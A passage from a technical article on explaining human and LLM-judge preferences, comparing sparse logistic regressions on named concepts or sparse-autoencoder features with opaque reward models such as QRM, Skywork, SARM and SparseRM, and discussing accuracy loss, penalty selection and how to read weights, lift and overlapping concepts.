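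The comparison is fairer when Calderon and colleagues leave one domain out of training and predict it with the shared weights. With the comparative coding, the regression's accuracy is 67.9% on UltraFeedback, 5.6 points below Skywork, and 60.5% on PKU, 3.5 points below QRM. On the forum domains, it still averages 62.6%, well above either reward model, but it was trained on the other forums. Each model does best on data like its training data. The experiment gives no reason to think that a readable model is generally more accurate than a reward model.

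### Where readable features lose accuracy

Movva and colleagues gave the opaque model a better chance by fine-tuning a reward model, built on Llama-3.2-3B, on each dataset and trying 12 combinations of settings. An 8-billion-parameter model was generally no better. On Community Alignment, their largest dataset, the larger model was right on 68.7% of held-out pairs and the smaller one on 68.6%.

The fine-tuned reward model has an average AUC of 0.766, compared with 0.672 for a logistic regression on the SAE features. If a model's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for the pairs that A won and one for the pairs that B won, these AUCs correspond to accuracies of roughly 70% and 62%.

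A third model, a logistic regression on all 1,536 entries of the embedding difference, helps show where accuracy is lost. The SAE computes its features from the same entries. Like the regression on SAE features, this model is a weighted sum and uses only the information in the embeddings, but it doesn't compress them. The drop in accuracy from the reward model to this regression therefore comes from using fixed embeddings and a weighted sum. The further drop to the regression on SAE features comes from compressing 1,536 numbers into 32, of which about four are active.

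| Dataset | Reward model | All embedding entries | SAE features | Lost with embeddings and a weighted sum | Lost in compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 0.058 | 0.024 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 0.142 | 0.060 |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 0.048 | 0.003 |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 0.063 | 0.053 |
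| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.063 | 0.030 |

About two-thirds of the average gap arises before the SAE compresses the embeddings. An SAE with more features could close some of the gap in the last column, but a weighted sum of features from the same embeddings is unlikely to close much of the gap in the column before it.

Movva and colleagues report that the SAE features achieve 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing and 84% of the embeddings' gain. Both percentages are averages of five ratios, one for each dataset. Dividing the average gains instead gives similar figures, 65% and 85%. The results vary widely between datasets, and the SAE features achieve 93% of the reward model's gain on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

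Votes on LMArena may be easy to explain because a few conspicuous features affect so many of them. Markdown formatting raises a response's win rate by 19 points, and refusals lower it by more. The reward model also has its lowest AUC on LMArena, which makes it easier to match with readable features.

HH-RLHF is the hardest case, and compression accounts for less than a third of its gap. The reward model takes both the prompt and the response as input, while the embeddings cover only the response. When Movva and colleagues added interactions between the prompt and response embeddings, AUC rose by only 0.027, less than a fifth of the 0.142 lost between the reward model and the embeddings. They suggest that the remaining gap may partly reflect information that is hard to capture from responses alone, such as whether an answer is correct for its prompt. Fine-tuning can also adapt how a model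 represents text to this task, whereas the embedding model is fixed.

The regression achieves its AUC of 0.672 using the features' numerical values, which the written descriptions match only loosely. A person who used the descriptions to judge which response had more of each feature, then applied the regression's weights, would probably predict preferences less well.

### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

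A regression with a few dozen or a few hundred weights soon gains little from additional labels, while a large network can keep improving. Calderon and colleagues compare the two at a sample size that favours the regression. Movva and colleagues use much larger datasets. Their LMArena data, for example, come from two releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering.

Reddit data allow the most direct comparison, because both studies use upvoted comments from the site. With only a few hundred training pairs per domain, the regression of Calderon and colleagues performs about as well as a fine-tuned language model. In the study by Movva and colleagues, the fine-tuned reward model far outperforms the regression, with an AUC of 0.833 against 0.717.

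The two sets of Reddit pairs differ, though. Calderon and colleagues choose pairs in which length and posting time can't explain the winner, while Movva and colleagues describe no such selection. The pairs used by Movva and colleagues may therefore contain easier cues, such as length, which a reward model can use along with subtler ones.

Gemini reads the prompt before it rates the responses, so its rating for "Accuracy" or "Relevance" can reflect whether an answer suits the question, while the SAE has only the embeddings of the two responses. Concept ratings can therefore give the regression information that it would otherwise need an opaque reward model to extract. However, Gemini then does more of the evaluation, and the regression weights don't show how it arrives at its ratings.

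The choice of baseline also widens the difference. The 67% figure comes from comparing readable features with a reward model tuned on the same dataset. In Calderon and colleagues, the highest-scoring opaque system is a prompted judge, and the reward models were not trained on the forum data. To separate these causes, researchers could train a regression on Gemini's ratings and a reward model on the same pairs, starting with a few thousand labels and adding more. If sample size explains most of the difference, the two would have similar accuracy at first, and the reward model would become more accurate than the regression as labels were added.

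### Copying judges and reward models

To predict a machine's preferences, the regression is trained on that machine's own choices. With the comparative coding, its predictions match the choices of the nine LLM judge configurations on 78.2% to 85.0% of pairs, but match those of the reward models QRM and Skywork on only 69.6% and 69.7%. The score coding gives slightly lower figures but the same pattern.

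Part of this difference arises because Calderon and colleagues remove the judges' ties from the test, which are likely to be close calls, but keep the close calls of QRM and Skywork.

Agreement between QRM and GPT-4o is 73.0% with GPT-4o as the answer key but 57.6% with QRM as the answer key. If GPT-4o's ties account for the difference, it ties on about 21% of pairs. The same calculation for the Gemini-1.5-Flash ensemble gives 10.7%, which is the tie rate that Calderon and colleagues report for that model with ten examples.

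If the regression had to guess on GPT-4o's ties, its agreement would fall from the published 80.0% to about 74%, and the gap between GPT-4o and QRM would shrink from ten points to about four. QRM still looks harder to copy.

The tie estimate also gives a baseline for predicting QRM's choices. With half a point for each tie, GPT-4o would match QRM on about 68% of pairs without having learned anything about it. The regression trained on QRM's choices reaches 69.6%, so it has learned little about QRM beyond what a general judge of quality would already predict. By comparison, the regression trained on GPT-4o's choices predicts them better than QRM does, by seven percentage points.

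Skywork makes the same choice as QRM on 90.5% of pairs, so QRM's choices are far from random. Guessing would match QRM on 50% of pairs, and the regression's improvement over that is just under half of Skywork's.

The agreement between the two reward models shows that the explanation misses something systematic in QRM's choices. It doesn't prove that a better list of concepts would close the accuracy gap, because Calderon and colleagues appear to count the two models as one family, and related models can share tendencies that have no simple name.

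The missing part could be a concept or an interaction, such as a fault that matters only when a response is also long. The success with LLM judges suggests that it is a concept, because the same weighted sum works fairly well when large language models given instructions produce both the ratings and the choices. A reward model may respond to aspects of the text that Gemini did not list, or rate the listed ones differently. This evidence is indirect, because QRM may also combine concepts less linearly than the judges do.

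A chart of concept weights for QRM therefore describes some tendencies in its choices. It can suggest what to investigate, such as whether QRM favours confident answers. But on about three in ten pairs, the regression picks the response that QRM scored lower, and the chart doesn't explain QRM's choice on those pairs.

High average agreement can also hide a domain where the explanation is poor. The regression matches GPT-4o on 74% to 87% of pairs in seven domains but on only 63.2% in legal advice. Agreement with most of the other judges also drops in legal advice, but not with QRM and Skywork, which the regression matches on 71.6% and 73.8% of legal pairs, above its average for each. The number of domain concepts seems unlikely to be the cause. Legal advice has the fewest, with 58, but software and food have only 65 each, and the judges' choices there are much easier to predict.

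### Reward models that compute named ratings

A developer can build a reward model whose last step is interpretable, instead of training a second model to imitate a finished one. The weights in the last step are used to compute the score, so an explanation based on them matches what the model does at that step.

A concept bottleneck makes a network predict named concepts first and then compute its output from those predictions. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models of this kind, which it calls multidimensional. A regression layer turns the hidden values of an existing reward model into ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, and a weighted sum of the ratings gives the final reward. The layer learns from responses that annotators have rated on each quality, which costs more than asking them only which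 response they prefer.

ArmoRM, a multidimensional model with about 7.5 billion parameters, scores 66.5 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models that covers factuality, mathematics, safety and other skills. Skywork, an ordinary reward model of the same size, scores 71.8. These scores are not comparable with the accuracies on preference pairs above, because guessing earns 25% on tasks such as the safety section, compared with 50% on pairs. ArmoRM and Skywork were also trained differently, so the gap of about five points doesn't isolate the effect of ArmoRM's named ratings on its score.

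The reader of such a model can see that a response lost points for verbosity, but not what in the text the network scored as verbosity. The method of Calderon and colleagues has the same limit, but uses Gemini in place of a trained layer. QRM, another model of this kind, learns scores for several qualities alongside the overall preference, yet the outside regression on 624 concepts still fails to predict about 30% of its choices. Even when a model has named ratings inside it, an outside observer's ratings of similar qualities may not reproduce its choices.

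The last step could be a decision tree instead of a weighted sum. For example, the tree could choose the safer response if the two differ greatly in their safety ratings, and the more helpful one otherwise. Fixed weights can only approximate this priority. A short tree is as easy to follow as a short list of weights, but a large tree is not. Whatever its size, the tree still uses ratings from the same opaque layer.

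A developer could also give an opaque model both the named ratings and the full text. The model could then use anything the ratings leave out, which might raise its accuracy. But the ratings would no longer account for the whole score, because the model could also infer the same information from the text. A concept whose rating has no apparent influence might still affect the score through the text.

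### SARM: a weighted sum inside the network

Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for ratings by using a sparse autoencoder. Their model, SARM, starts from a Llama-3 language model and keeps only the first half of its layers. The researchers train an SAE on the hidden values that this half produces at the last word or punctuation mark of each text, using about 50 million text sequences. They then attach the SAE's encoder to the half-network and compute the reward as

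r = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ its weight. This is the weighted-sum reward from which logistic regression on feature differences follows. In the second stage, they train the weights and the language model's remaining layers on the Skywork preference data, about 80,000 pairs, and leave the encoder unchanged.

GPT-4o labels features based on passages that activate them. A feature labeled as calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one labeled as harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.00088. The weights are small because many features contribute to each score.

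The largest version, SARM-4B, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than every rival in the comparison, including GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and a 70-billion-parameter reward model at 72.2. The two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, below every rival. The rivals' scores come from the benchmark's 2025 leaderboard, so the comparison doesn't cover newer reward models.

SARM-4B is good evidence that a weighted sum of sparse features can be competitive, but weaker evidence that the SAE makes a reward model more accurate. Skywork is probably the closest opaque counterpart, since its developers produced the data SARM was trained on. SARM's 1.8-point lead could come from other differences between the two models, such as the number of layers or the training settings. Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size, and the score fell to 68.4, which shows that training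 the SAE first helps within their design. A comparison with the same half-network and an ordinary output layer would show more directly how much readability reduces accuracy.

SARM is also much harder to read than a list of 32 features. Its SAE has 16 times as many features as the language model has hidden values, which comes to 65,536 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Only 192 features are active for any one response, but no L1 penalty limits how many have a non-zero weight. To explain a preference between two responses, a reader might need to examine almost 400 features.

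The feature names are also imprecise. The feature named for ethical considerations is active on a polite offer to answer further questions, and the one named for derogatory and offensive content is active on advice to live frugally under an alias. Half of a language model still determines which features activate, and training on preferences changes that half.

The weighted sum makes SARM easy to adjust. Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose clearly for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for everything else. Under the formula, changing the weight cannot affect a response's score when the feature is inactive. The experiment also showed that this feature is mostly inactive outside the intended cases, which depends on the network and not on the formula.

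### SparseRM: readable directions and an opaque head

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) aims for a reward model that needs fewer resources, and leaves the language model unchanged. It runs an existing SAE on preferred and rejected responses and counts how often each feature is active in each group. It keeps the 128 features most skewed towards the preferred responses and the 128 most skewed towards the rejected ones.

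SparseRM measures how far the response's hidden values point along the fixed decoder directions of these 256 SAE features, rather than using the features' activations. These projections are rarely zero, so they aren't sparse like the activations, but they give the model more information. A small neural network with 512 hidden units, called the reward head, turns the 256 numbers into a score.

Liu and colleagues tested several inputs to the reward head, using hidden values from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table shows how often each version scored the preferred response higher.

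| Input to the reward head | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hidden values | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Projections on 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Projections on random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| SAE activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

These accuracies are far above the roughly 60% that Calderon and colleagues report on their PKU safety pairs. The safety data here come from the same PKU project, but the pairs here are probably much more clear-cut, so the difference is little evidence about which method is better. Within the table, reducing the hidden values to 256 projections lowers accuracy by almost nothing. Using the SAE activations, the sparse quantities that researchers usually describe in words, lowers it by about two points.

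The random directions come within one to three points of the selected ones, so information about the preferred response is spread widely through the hidden values. A model can therefore predict well from directions that have no special connection with the reasons for a preference, which makes the 94.4% limited evidence that the selected directions capture those reasons.

Liu and colleagues also used the reward models to filter training pairs for a language model. Filtering with SparseRM scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than filtering with the version that uses all hidden values. They argue that the selected directions are more stable when the responses come from a new source. The advantage is tentative because the differences are small and the test sets for safety and red-teaming have about 1,000 examples.

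SparseRM trains less than 1% as many parameters as a standard reward model, mostly because it leaves the language model unchanged, which does not make its scores easier to interpret. Its reward head takes projections onto 256 directions and has about 131,000 weights between them and the hidden units. The effect of one direction depends on the values of the others, so no direction has a fixed weight that a reader could look up. SARM has a fixed weight for each feature, but it has tens of thousands of features.

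## What accuracy is lost as the list gets shorter

SARM sets all but 192 of its features to zero for any one response, but tens of thousands of features can have a weight in its formula. Researchers use "sparse" to refer to three different numbers, so whether such a model is sparse depends on which one is counted.

Three feature counts are relevant here, and the two main studies limit different ones. Weight sparsity is the number of features with a non-zero weight in the whole model, which is the length of the list a reader has to study. Activation sparsity is the number of features that are non-zero for one preference pair, and so could help to explain that choice. Dictionary size is the number of features to which the regression could give a weight.

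| | Calderon and colleagues | Movva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the dictionary | 624 concepts | 32 SAE features |
| Active features per pair | Relevant concepts on which the responses differ | About four |
| Non-zero weights | Limited by the L1 penalty | Up to 32, with no L1 penalty |

### Fewer weights on named concepts

Calderon and colleagues fitted their hierarchical model at five values of each penalty, using the comparative coding and averaging over ten random seeds. The table shows the number of non-zero weights when the model explains human preferences. In the left half, λ_b (the penalty on shared weights) rises while λ_s (the penalty on domain corrections) stays at 0.016. In the right half, λ_s rises while λ_b stays at 0.063. Each total is the number of shared weights plus eight times the average number of corrections per domain, so it can be off by a few due to rounding.

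| Penalty being raised | λ_b: shared | λ_b: per domain | λ_b: total | λ_s: shared | λ_s: per domain | λ_s: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 52 | 23 | 236 | 11 | 53 | 435 |
| 0.016 | 44 | 24 | 236 | 18 | 27 | 234 |
| 0.031 | 30 | 25 | 230 | 21 | 7 | 77 |
| 0.063 | 18 | 27 | 234 | 25 | 1 | 33 |
| 0.125 | 6 | 29 | 238 | 26 | 0 | 26 |

Raising the shared penalty leaves the total number of shared weights and domain corrections almost unchanged, because the model adds corrections as it drops shared weights. For Gemini-1.5-Flash, the total grows from about 207 to 257. Counting only the shared weights would make the explanation of human preferences seem almost nine times shorter. A reader interested in a single domain does get a shorter list, at most 35 concepts instead of 75, because it leaves out the other seven domains' corrections.

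Raising the penalty on corrections shortens the model from about 435 weights to 26. The accuracies printed on the chart range from 63.0% to 65.0% for human preferences, from 82.3% to 84.2% for Gemini-1.5-Flash and for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, and from 67.7% to 69.2% for the reward model QRM. Some of these accuracies are for the full model and others are for predictions from the shared weights alone, so they don't give an accuracy for each list length.

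The shortest list has no corrections left, so the model is just an L1-penalised regression on the shared concepts. Calderon and colleagues separately tested a shared-only model, which is a reasonable guide to how well 26 weights can predict, although they tuned its penalty and its exact number of weights may differ. It is 3.2 points less accurate than the full model for human preferences, but only 0.6 points less accurate for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning and for Gemini-1.5-Flash, and 0.3 points less accurate for QRM. The full model needs up to about 240 corrections to achieve these gains at the penalty settings used for tuning.

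Human preferences also lose their shared weights faster. At the highest shared penalty, 6 remain for people, 12 for QRM and 17 for each of the two judges. One reason may be that people's preferences differ more between domains, and another may be noise in the labels. Suppose the clearer response should win 80% of the pairs in which clarity differs, but annotators record the wrong winner in a fifth of them. The observed win rate falls to 68%, and the slope, which must exceed the penalty for clarity to get a non-zero weight, falls by 40%. A concept could then have a non-zero weight for a consistent judge and none for people who care about it just as much, so a shorter list at the same penalty doesn't prove that people consider fewer things.

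Short lists also save money, because Gemini has to rate only the concepts with non-zero weights to predict a new choice. The prompts leave out the definitions of the other concepts.

### A few concepts with much of the effect

*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* (2025), an earlier workshop version of the study by Movva and colleagues, makes a stronger claim for short lists. It reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal that embeddings can predict across six datasets. The abstract doesn't name the "feature selection" method used to choose these concepts from SAE features, so the result can't be credited to an L1 penalty. "Much of" is also imprecise, and the comparison is with a regression on embeddings, which is an easier standard than a fine-tuned reward model.

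The effects in the later version make the claim plausible. On LMArena, responses differ in Markdown formatting in 45% of pairs, and the response with more formatting has a win rate 19 points higher than the other, so it wins about 59.5% of those pairs. A model that used only this feature and guessed on the rest would be right on about 54.3% of all pairs. Refusal has a larger effect, 31 points, but separates the responses in only 16% of pairs, so a model using it alone would be right on about 52.5%. Avoiding sexual roleplay has an effect of 14 points and separates the responses in 9% of pairs, so a model using it alone would be right on about 50.6%.

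If formatting and refusals never differed in the same pair, the two features together would raise accuracy almost 7 points above guessing. A model with all 32 features has an AUC of 0.700 on LMArena, which corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 64%, or about 14 points above guessing. By this rough estimate, two features account for nearly half of the improvement and the other 30 for the rest. The first few concepts on a list can add several points of accuracy, while the twentieth may add almost nothing.

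### More features to choose from

A larger dictionary could help by including a missing reason or by splitting a vague feature into precise ones. Movva and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with 16, 32, 64 and 128 features on each of their seven datasets. Average AUC on validation data did not improve with size. The share of features that were both readable and distinct from the others fell from 39.3% with 32 features to 29.2% with 128.

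By these percentages, the number of usable features still grows, from about 13 in the smaller SAE to about 37 in the larger one, even though their share falls. Someone who wants to know how responses differ may therefore prefer 128 features, but the larger set adds little to an account of what annotators reward. Elsewhere in the study, an average of 18.0 of 32 features (56%) count as readable and distinct, and the paper doesn't explain why this is so much higher than 39.3%. The decline within the sweep is therefore more informative than either percentage.

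Compressing the embeddings into 32 features loses some accuracy, so the result is surprising at first. The number of active features may explain it. If an SAE keeps only four features active for each pair, the regression has to predict each choice from about four numbers, however large the dictionary. In a dictionary of 128 features, the average feature is also active in only one pair in 32, compared with one in eight in a dictionary of 32. With 2,800 pairs, that leaves about 88 from which to estimate its weight, instead of 350.

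Movva and colleagues report that allowing more active features also brought only minimal gains in accuracy and made the features more repetitive and harder to interpret. They suggest that long responses may need more active features, because they can differ in more ways, and that datasets with varied prompts may need a larger dictionary. They choose both numbers by looking for little repetition and many features with significant descriptions. Neither criterion uses the preference labels, so their dictionary isn't tuned to predict choices.

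### Thirty-two features obtained in five ways

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) fix the list at 32 features and vary how they obtain them. They combine pairs from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM, remove prompts with objectively correct answers, and have three LLM judges choose a winner in each of the remaining 27,734 pairs. They start from the same kind of OpenAI embeddings as Movva and colleagues.

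Three of the methods work on the difference between the two responses' embeddings. One takes its first 32 principal components, and another trains an SAE with 32 features. The third trains an SAE with 128 features and uses the lasso to select the 32 that best predict a judge's choices. The other two methods first train a small neural network to predict the judge's choices, then apply either principal components or an SAE to its last hidden layer.

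GPT-5.1 describes the features, and GPT-5-mini tests the descriptions on 100 pairs with strong activations. The method is otherwise similar to that of Movva and colleagues. A feature counts as readable if its description passes the test. To measure predictive performance, Wedgwood and colleagues fit a logistic regression with a ridge penalty to all 32 features, readable or not, and calculate its AUC on a fifth of the data.

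| Method | Readable features out of 32 | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AUC, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SAE with 32 features | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SAE with 128 features, then lasso | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Trained network, then principal components | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Trained network, then SAE | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

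Selecting features with the lasso raises the AUC by only 0.01 or 0.02 over the plain SAE. With about 5,500 test pairs, each AUC has a margin of error of roughly 0.015, so the gain may not be real. The number of readable features falls from 18 to somewhere between 7 and 17, depending on the judge.

Wedgwood and colleagues give no reason for this fall. The larger dictionary could be responsible, because the lasso chose from 128 features while the plain SAE had 32. In the sweep by Movva and colleagues, 29.2% of the features in a dictionary of 128 were readable and distinct. At that rate, 32 features picked at random would include about nine readable and distinct ones, which is within the range of 7 to 17. The lasso also selects only for prediction, and a feature that mixes several differences can predict well without having a simple description. Selection does seem to matter, because the SAE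 is trained without the judges' choices and all three judges therefore share the same 128 features, yet the number of readable ones selected varies by ten. Some of that variation may come from how GPT-5.1 happened to describe the features. Picking 32 of the 128 at random and counting the readable ones would show how much of the fall comes from the lasso.

The trained networks predict far better with the same number of features, so list length alone doesn't determine accuracy. These networks learn their features from the judges' choices, and each feature can hold information that no short description captures. Their last hidden layer has only 32 values, so 32 principal components preserve all of it.

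Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the higher AUC to a nonlinear relation between embedding differences and choices. But their networks also take the prompt's embedding as input, which the first three methods don't, so some of the gain may come from that extra information. Wedgwood and colleagues don't say whether the network and the final regression used the same test pairs. If the regression was tested on pairs used to train the network, the AUCs of 0.81 to 0.84 are too high.

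### Choosing the penalty strength

With an L1 penalty, choosing a list length means choosing λ. The most common method is to take the λ with the lowest average logistic loss in cross-validation. The one-standard-error rule instead takes the largest λ whose loss is within one standard error of the lowest. A researcher can also limit the number of features in advance and take the smallest λ that keeps the list within that limit.

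In cross-validation too, each mirrored copy must be in the same fold as its original. Separating them makes long lists look more accurate than they are and favours a λ that is too small. Calderon and colleagues add the copies before cross-validation and don't say whether they keep each pair in the same fold.

The following illustrative path assumes 2,800 pairs of responses and 200 unrelated concepts, with the two responses differing on each concept in 45% of pairs. For five strong concepts, the response with more of the concept wins 60% of the pairs that differ on it. For 15 weak concepts it wins 54%, and for the other 180, which have no effect, it wins half. The numbers in the path are approximate averages over many such datasets, and λ multiplies the penalty, which is added to the average loss per pair.

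| λ | Concepts on the list | Of these, concepts with a real effect | Loss on new pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 5 | 5 | 0.676 | 60.3% |
| 0.021 | 10 | 10 | 0.656 | 62.1% |
| 0.015 | 18 | 15 | 0.647 | 62.9% |
| 0.012 | 28 | 17 | 0.642 | 63.2% |
| 0.007 | 68 | 19 | 0.638 | 63.3% |
| 0 | 200 | 20 | 0.662 | 61.7% |

The lowest loss is at λ = 0.007, which gives a list of 68 concepts, 49 of which have no effect on anyone's choice. The standard error of the loss is about 0.006, so the one-standard-error rule allows any loss up to 0.644, which leads to λ = 0.012 and 28 concepts. A limit of ten gives λ = 0.021 and an average of ten concepts, nearly all of which matter. Accuracy falls by 1.2 points from 68 concepts to ten, and by another 1.8 from ten to five. A model with ten concepts predicts slightly better than an unpenalized model with all 200.

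A long list gives the lowest loss because the penalty also shrinks the weights that matter. Lowering λ from 0.012 to 0.007 raises the average weight on a strong concept from 0.29 to 0.34, closer to its unpenalised value of 0.40. This improves the predictions more than the extra concepts harm them, since a concept with no effect has an average weight of only about 0.03 when it is on the list. Cross-validation can therefore choose a λ that predicts well and still produce a list made up mostly of concepts with no effect. These concepts rarely have the largest weights, but a reader who counts all 68 concepts on the list as reasons for people's choices will be wrong about most of them.

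Some of the accuracy lost with a short list is lost because the penalty shrinks the weights, and this part can be recovered. Refitting the weights of the ten concepts without the penalty lowers the loss from 0.656 to about 0.644, close to that of the penalised list of 28, and raises accuracy from 62.1% to 62.6%. Comparing refitted models is therefore a fairer way to judge how much a short list leaves out than comparing the accuracy of penalised ones.

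The one-standard-error rule is a convention for preferring shorter lists, and it doesn't show that the shorter list predicts as well as the one with the lowest loss. The standard error measures uncertainty about the loss at one value of λ. The difference between two models' losses is usually known more precisely, because models tested on the same pairs tend to have high losses on the same ones. A fixed limit on the list's length has no statistical basis, but it is the simplest choice when a person has to read the result.

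Calderon and colleagues choose the penalties by cross-validation for their accuracy results but set them by hand for the charts of concept weights. In the charts, the shared penalty λ_b is twice the largest value in the cross-validation, so the 66.0% accuracy on human preferences comes from models with weaker shared penalties than the charted one. The researchers acknowledge that the explanation is sensitive to these settings, but report that the concepts with the largest weights stay roughly the same.

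## Reading the weights, and how they can mislead

Once a researcher has fixed the penalty strength, the explanation is a list of concepts, each with a weight. To interpret "Expertise: 0.1" as a statement about preferences, a reader needs to know the weight's unit and which other features the regression held constant.

### Log-odds and win rates

If P is the predicted probability that response A wins, the odds of A winning are P/(1 − P). Logistic regression is a weighted sum on the scale of their logarithm:

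log(P / (1 − P)) = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ.

Raising feature j by one unit adds wⱼ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e to the power wⱼ. The invented weight of 0.9 on "gives a direct answer" multiplies the odds by about 2.5. If the two responses are otherwise even, A's chance rises from 50% to 71%. If other features already give A a 90% chance, the same weight raises it only to 96%.

Movva and colleagues mistakenly write that a feature's weight multiplies the log-odds. When both options in a pair are equally likely to be preferred, the log-odds are zero, so multiplying them would change nothing.

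They standardise each feature, so each weight measures the effect of a one-standard-deviation change. Because a standard deviation of an SAE feature is hard for most readers to picture, they also report a change in win rate. For each feature, they exclude the pairs where it is zero and code the rest as 1 if response A has more of it and 0 if response B does. They fit a regression on this code and the difference in word count, then compare the predicted win rates for the two codes at the same length difference. The 19-point effect of Markdown formatting on LMArena is therefore the difference in predicted win rate between having more formatting than the other response and having less.

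The change in win rate shows how strongly people react to a feature when it differs, while the standardised weight also reflects how often it differs, so the two measures can rank features differently. In PRISM, answering only "yes" lowers the win rate by 32 points, and declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic lowers it by 14. The first feature is active in 3% of pairs and the second in 20%. If both took only the values 1, 0 and −1, their standardised weights would be about −0.11 and −0.13, so the feature with less than half the effect on win rate would have the weight that is larger in size.

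Each published win-rate change comes from a regression on one feature and length, while the AUC figures come from a regression on all the features together. The win-rate changes therefore can't be added up. On LMArena, refusing lowers the win rate by 31 points and cautious, noncommittal framing lowers it by 21, but these features probably overlap, so a cautious refusal would not necessarily lower it by 52.

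### Lift

Calderon and colleagues report lift, the relative change in predicted probability when one concept rises by one unit. For a pair with weighted sum z and a concept with weight w,

lift = (σ(z + w) − σ(z)) / σ(z).

The slope of σ at z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so for a small weight σ(z + w) is close to σ(z) + σ(z)(1 − σ(z))w. Subtracting σ(z) and dividing by it gives

lift ≈ (1 − σ(z))w.

The data contain a mirrored copy of every pair, so the average predicted probability is exactly one half. The average lift is therefore about w/2, or 50·w per cent.

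For a weight of 0.2, the approximation gives a lift of 10%. The exact lift from even odds is 9.97%, since σ(0.2) is 0.5498. The approximation works well for the weights in the study, which are all below 0.25 in absolute value. It would fail for the unpenalised weight of 2.20 on citing a source in the earlier example. There it gives a lift of 110%, which would turn a 50% chance into an impossible 105%. The true lift is 80%.

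A lift of 10% means a rise from 50% to 55%, which is five percentage points. Lift is easy to confuse with the win-rate change, which is measured in points. Lift compares having more of the feature with having the same amount as the other response, while the win-rate change compares having more with having less. The two give the same number for a feature coded 1 or −1 in an otherwise even pair. With a weight of 0.2, the response with more of the feature wins about 55% of the time and the one with less wins about 45%, so the lift is 9.97% and the win-rate change is 9.97 points.

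The published lift charts use the score coding, where a unit is one point on Gemini's seven-point scale. A concept with a lift of 3% per point can matter more than one with a lift of 5% if the first concept's ratings often differ by several points.

The approximation also lets a chart split a lift into the part from the shared weight and the part from the domain correction. For example, a shared weight of 0.08 gives a lift of 4% and a correction of −0.02 gives −1%, so the total lift in that domain is 3%.

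### Explaining one decision

A global explanation describes the whole model, and a local one describes its prediction for a single pair. For a local explanation, Calderon and colleagues calculate the lift at that pair's own probability instead of averaging. With a weight of 0.2, the lift is 3.8% if A starts with an 80% chance and 17% if it starts with a 20% chance. The probability rises by nearly the same amount in both cases, 3.0 and 3.4 percentage points, so much of the difference in lift comes from dividing by a smaller starting probability.

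Local lift also doesn't show which concepts decided a pair. It predicts the effect of one more unit of a concept, and for a given pair it depends only on the concept's weight, so it ranks the concepts in the same order for every pair in a domain. The contributions wⱼxⱼ do show which concepts were decisive. In the hot dog example, directness contributes 0.9 in favour of the "yes" response and emojis contribute 0.4 against it.

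A concept on which the two responses don't differ contributes nothing, however large its weight.

Contributions explain only the regression's choice. On roughly one-third of human pairs, the regression picks the response that people rejected, and the contributions add up in favor of that response.

### Overlapping concepts

If a researcher accidentally includes "gives a direct answer" twice, under two names, the predictions depend only on the sum of the two weights. In the earlier example, directness had a weight of 0.22 under the L1 penalty at λ = 0.02, and that weight can be divided between the two copies in many ways.

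| Weight on first copy | Weight on second copy | Sum, which sets the predictions | Sum of absolute weights, which sets the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.32 | −0.10 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

Every split in which neither weight is negative has the same loss and the same penalty, so the resulting split depends on the solver. Starting from zero, coordinate descent puts all the weight on whichever copy it updates first, while proximal gradient descent divides it equally. A reader who sees the first row might conclude that the second concept is irrelevant, although it predicts people's choices exactly as well as the first.

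Real concepts are rarely exact copies, but when two are close, a few pairs can decide which enters the model first. Suppose "Accuracy" and "Factuality" differ in only 100 of 2,800 pairs, where they favour opposite responses. If the more accurate response wins 55 of those 100, "Accuracy" enters first. A fair coin gives 55 or more heads in 100 tosses about 18% of the time, so another sample could easily reverse the order.

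Two nearly identical ratings can also both keep a weight. If they measure the same quality with separate errors, their average is more reliable than either one, so the regression predicts better with both. This may be why "Expertise" and "Depth of Knowledge" appear together near the top of many of the charts. Each rating's weight then understates the importance of the quality they share.

Calderon and colleagues find that "Accuracy" and "Factuality" are among the top shared concepts for GPT-4o but have no shared weight for humans. They suggest that forum users, who are mostly not experts, favour responses that sound knowledgeable but are less able to check them. That may be true, but "Expertise" has a large weight for humans, and Gemini probably rates accurate responses as more expert. The missing weight for accuracy could therefore mean that accuracy adds little to a prediction that already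 uses expertise.

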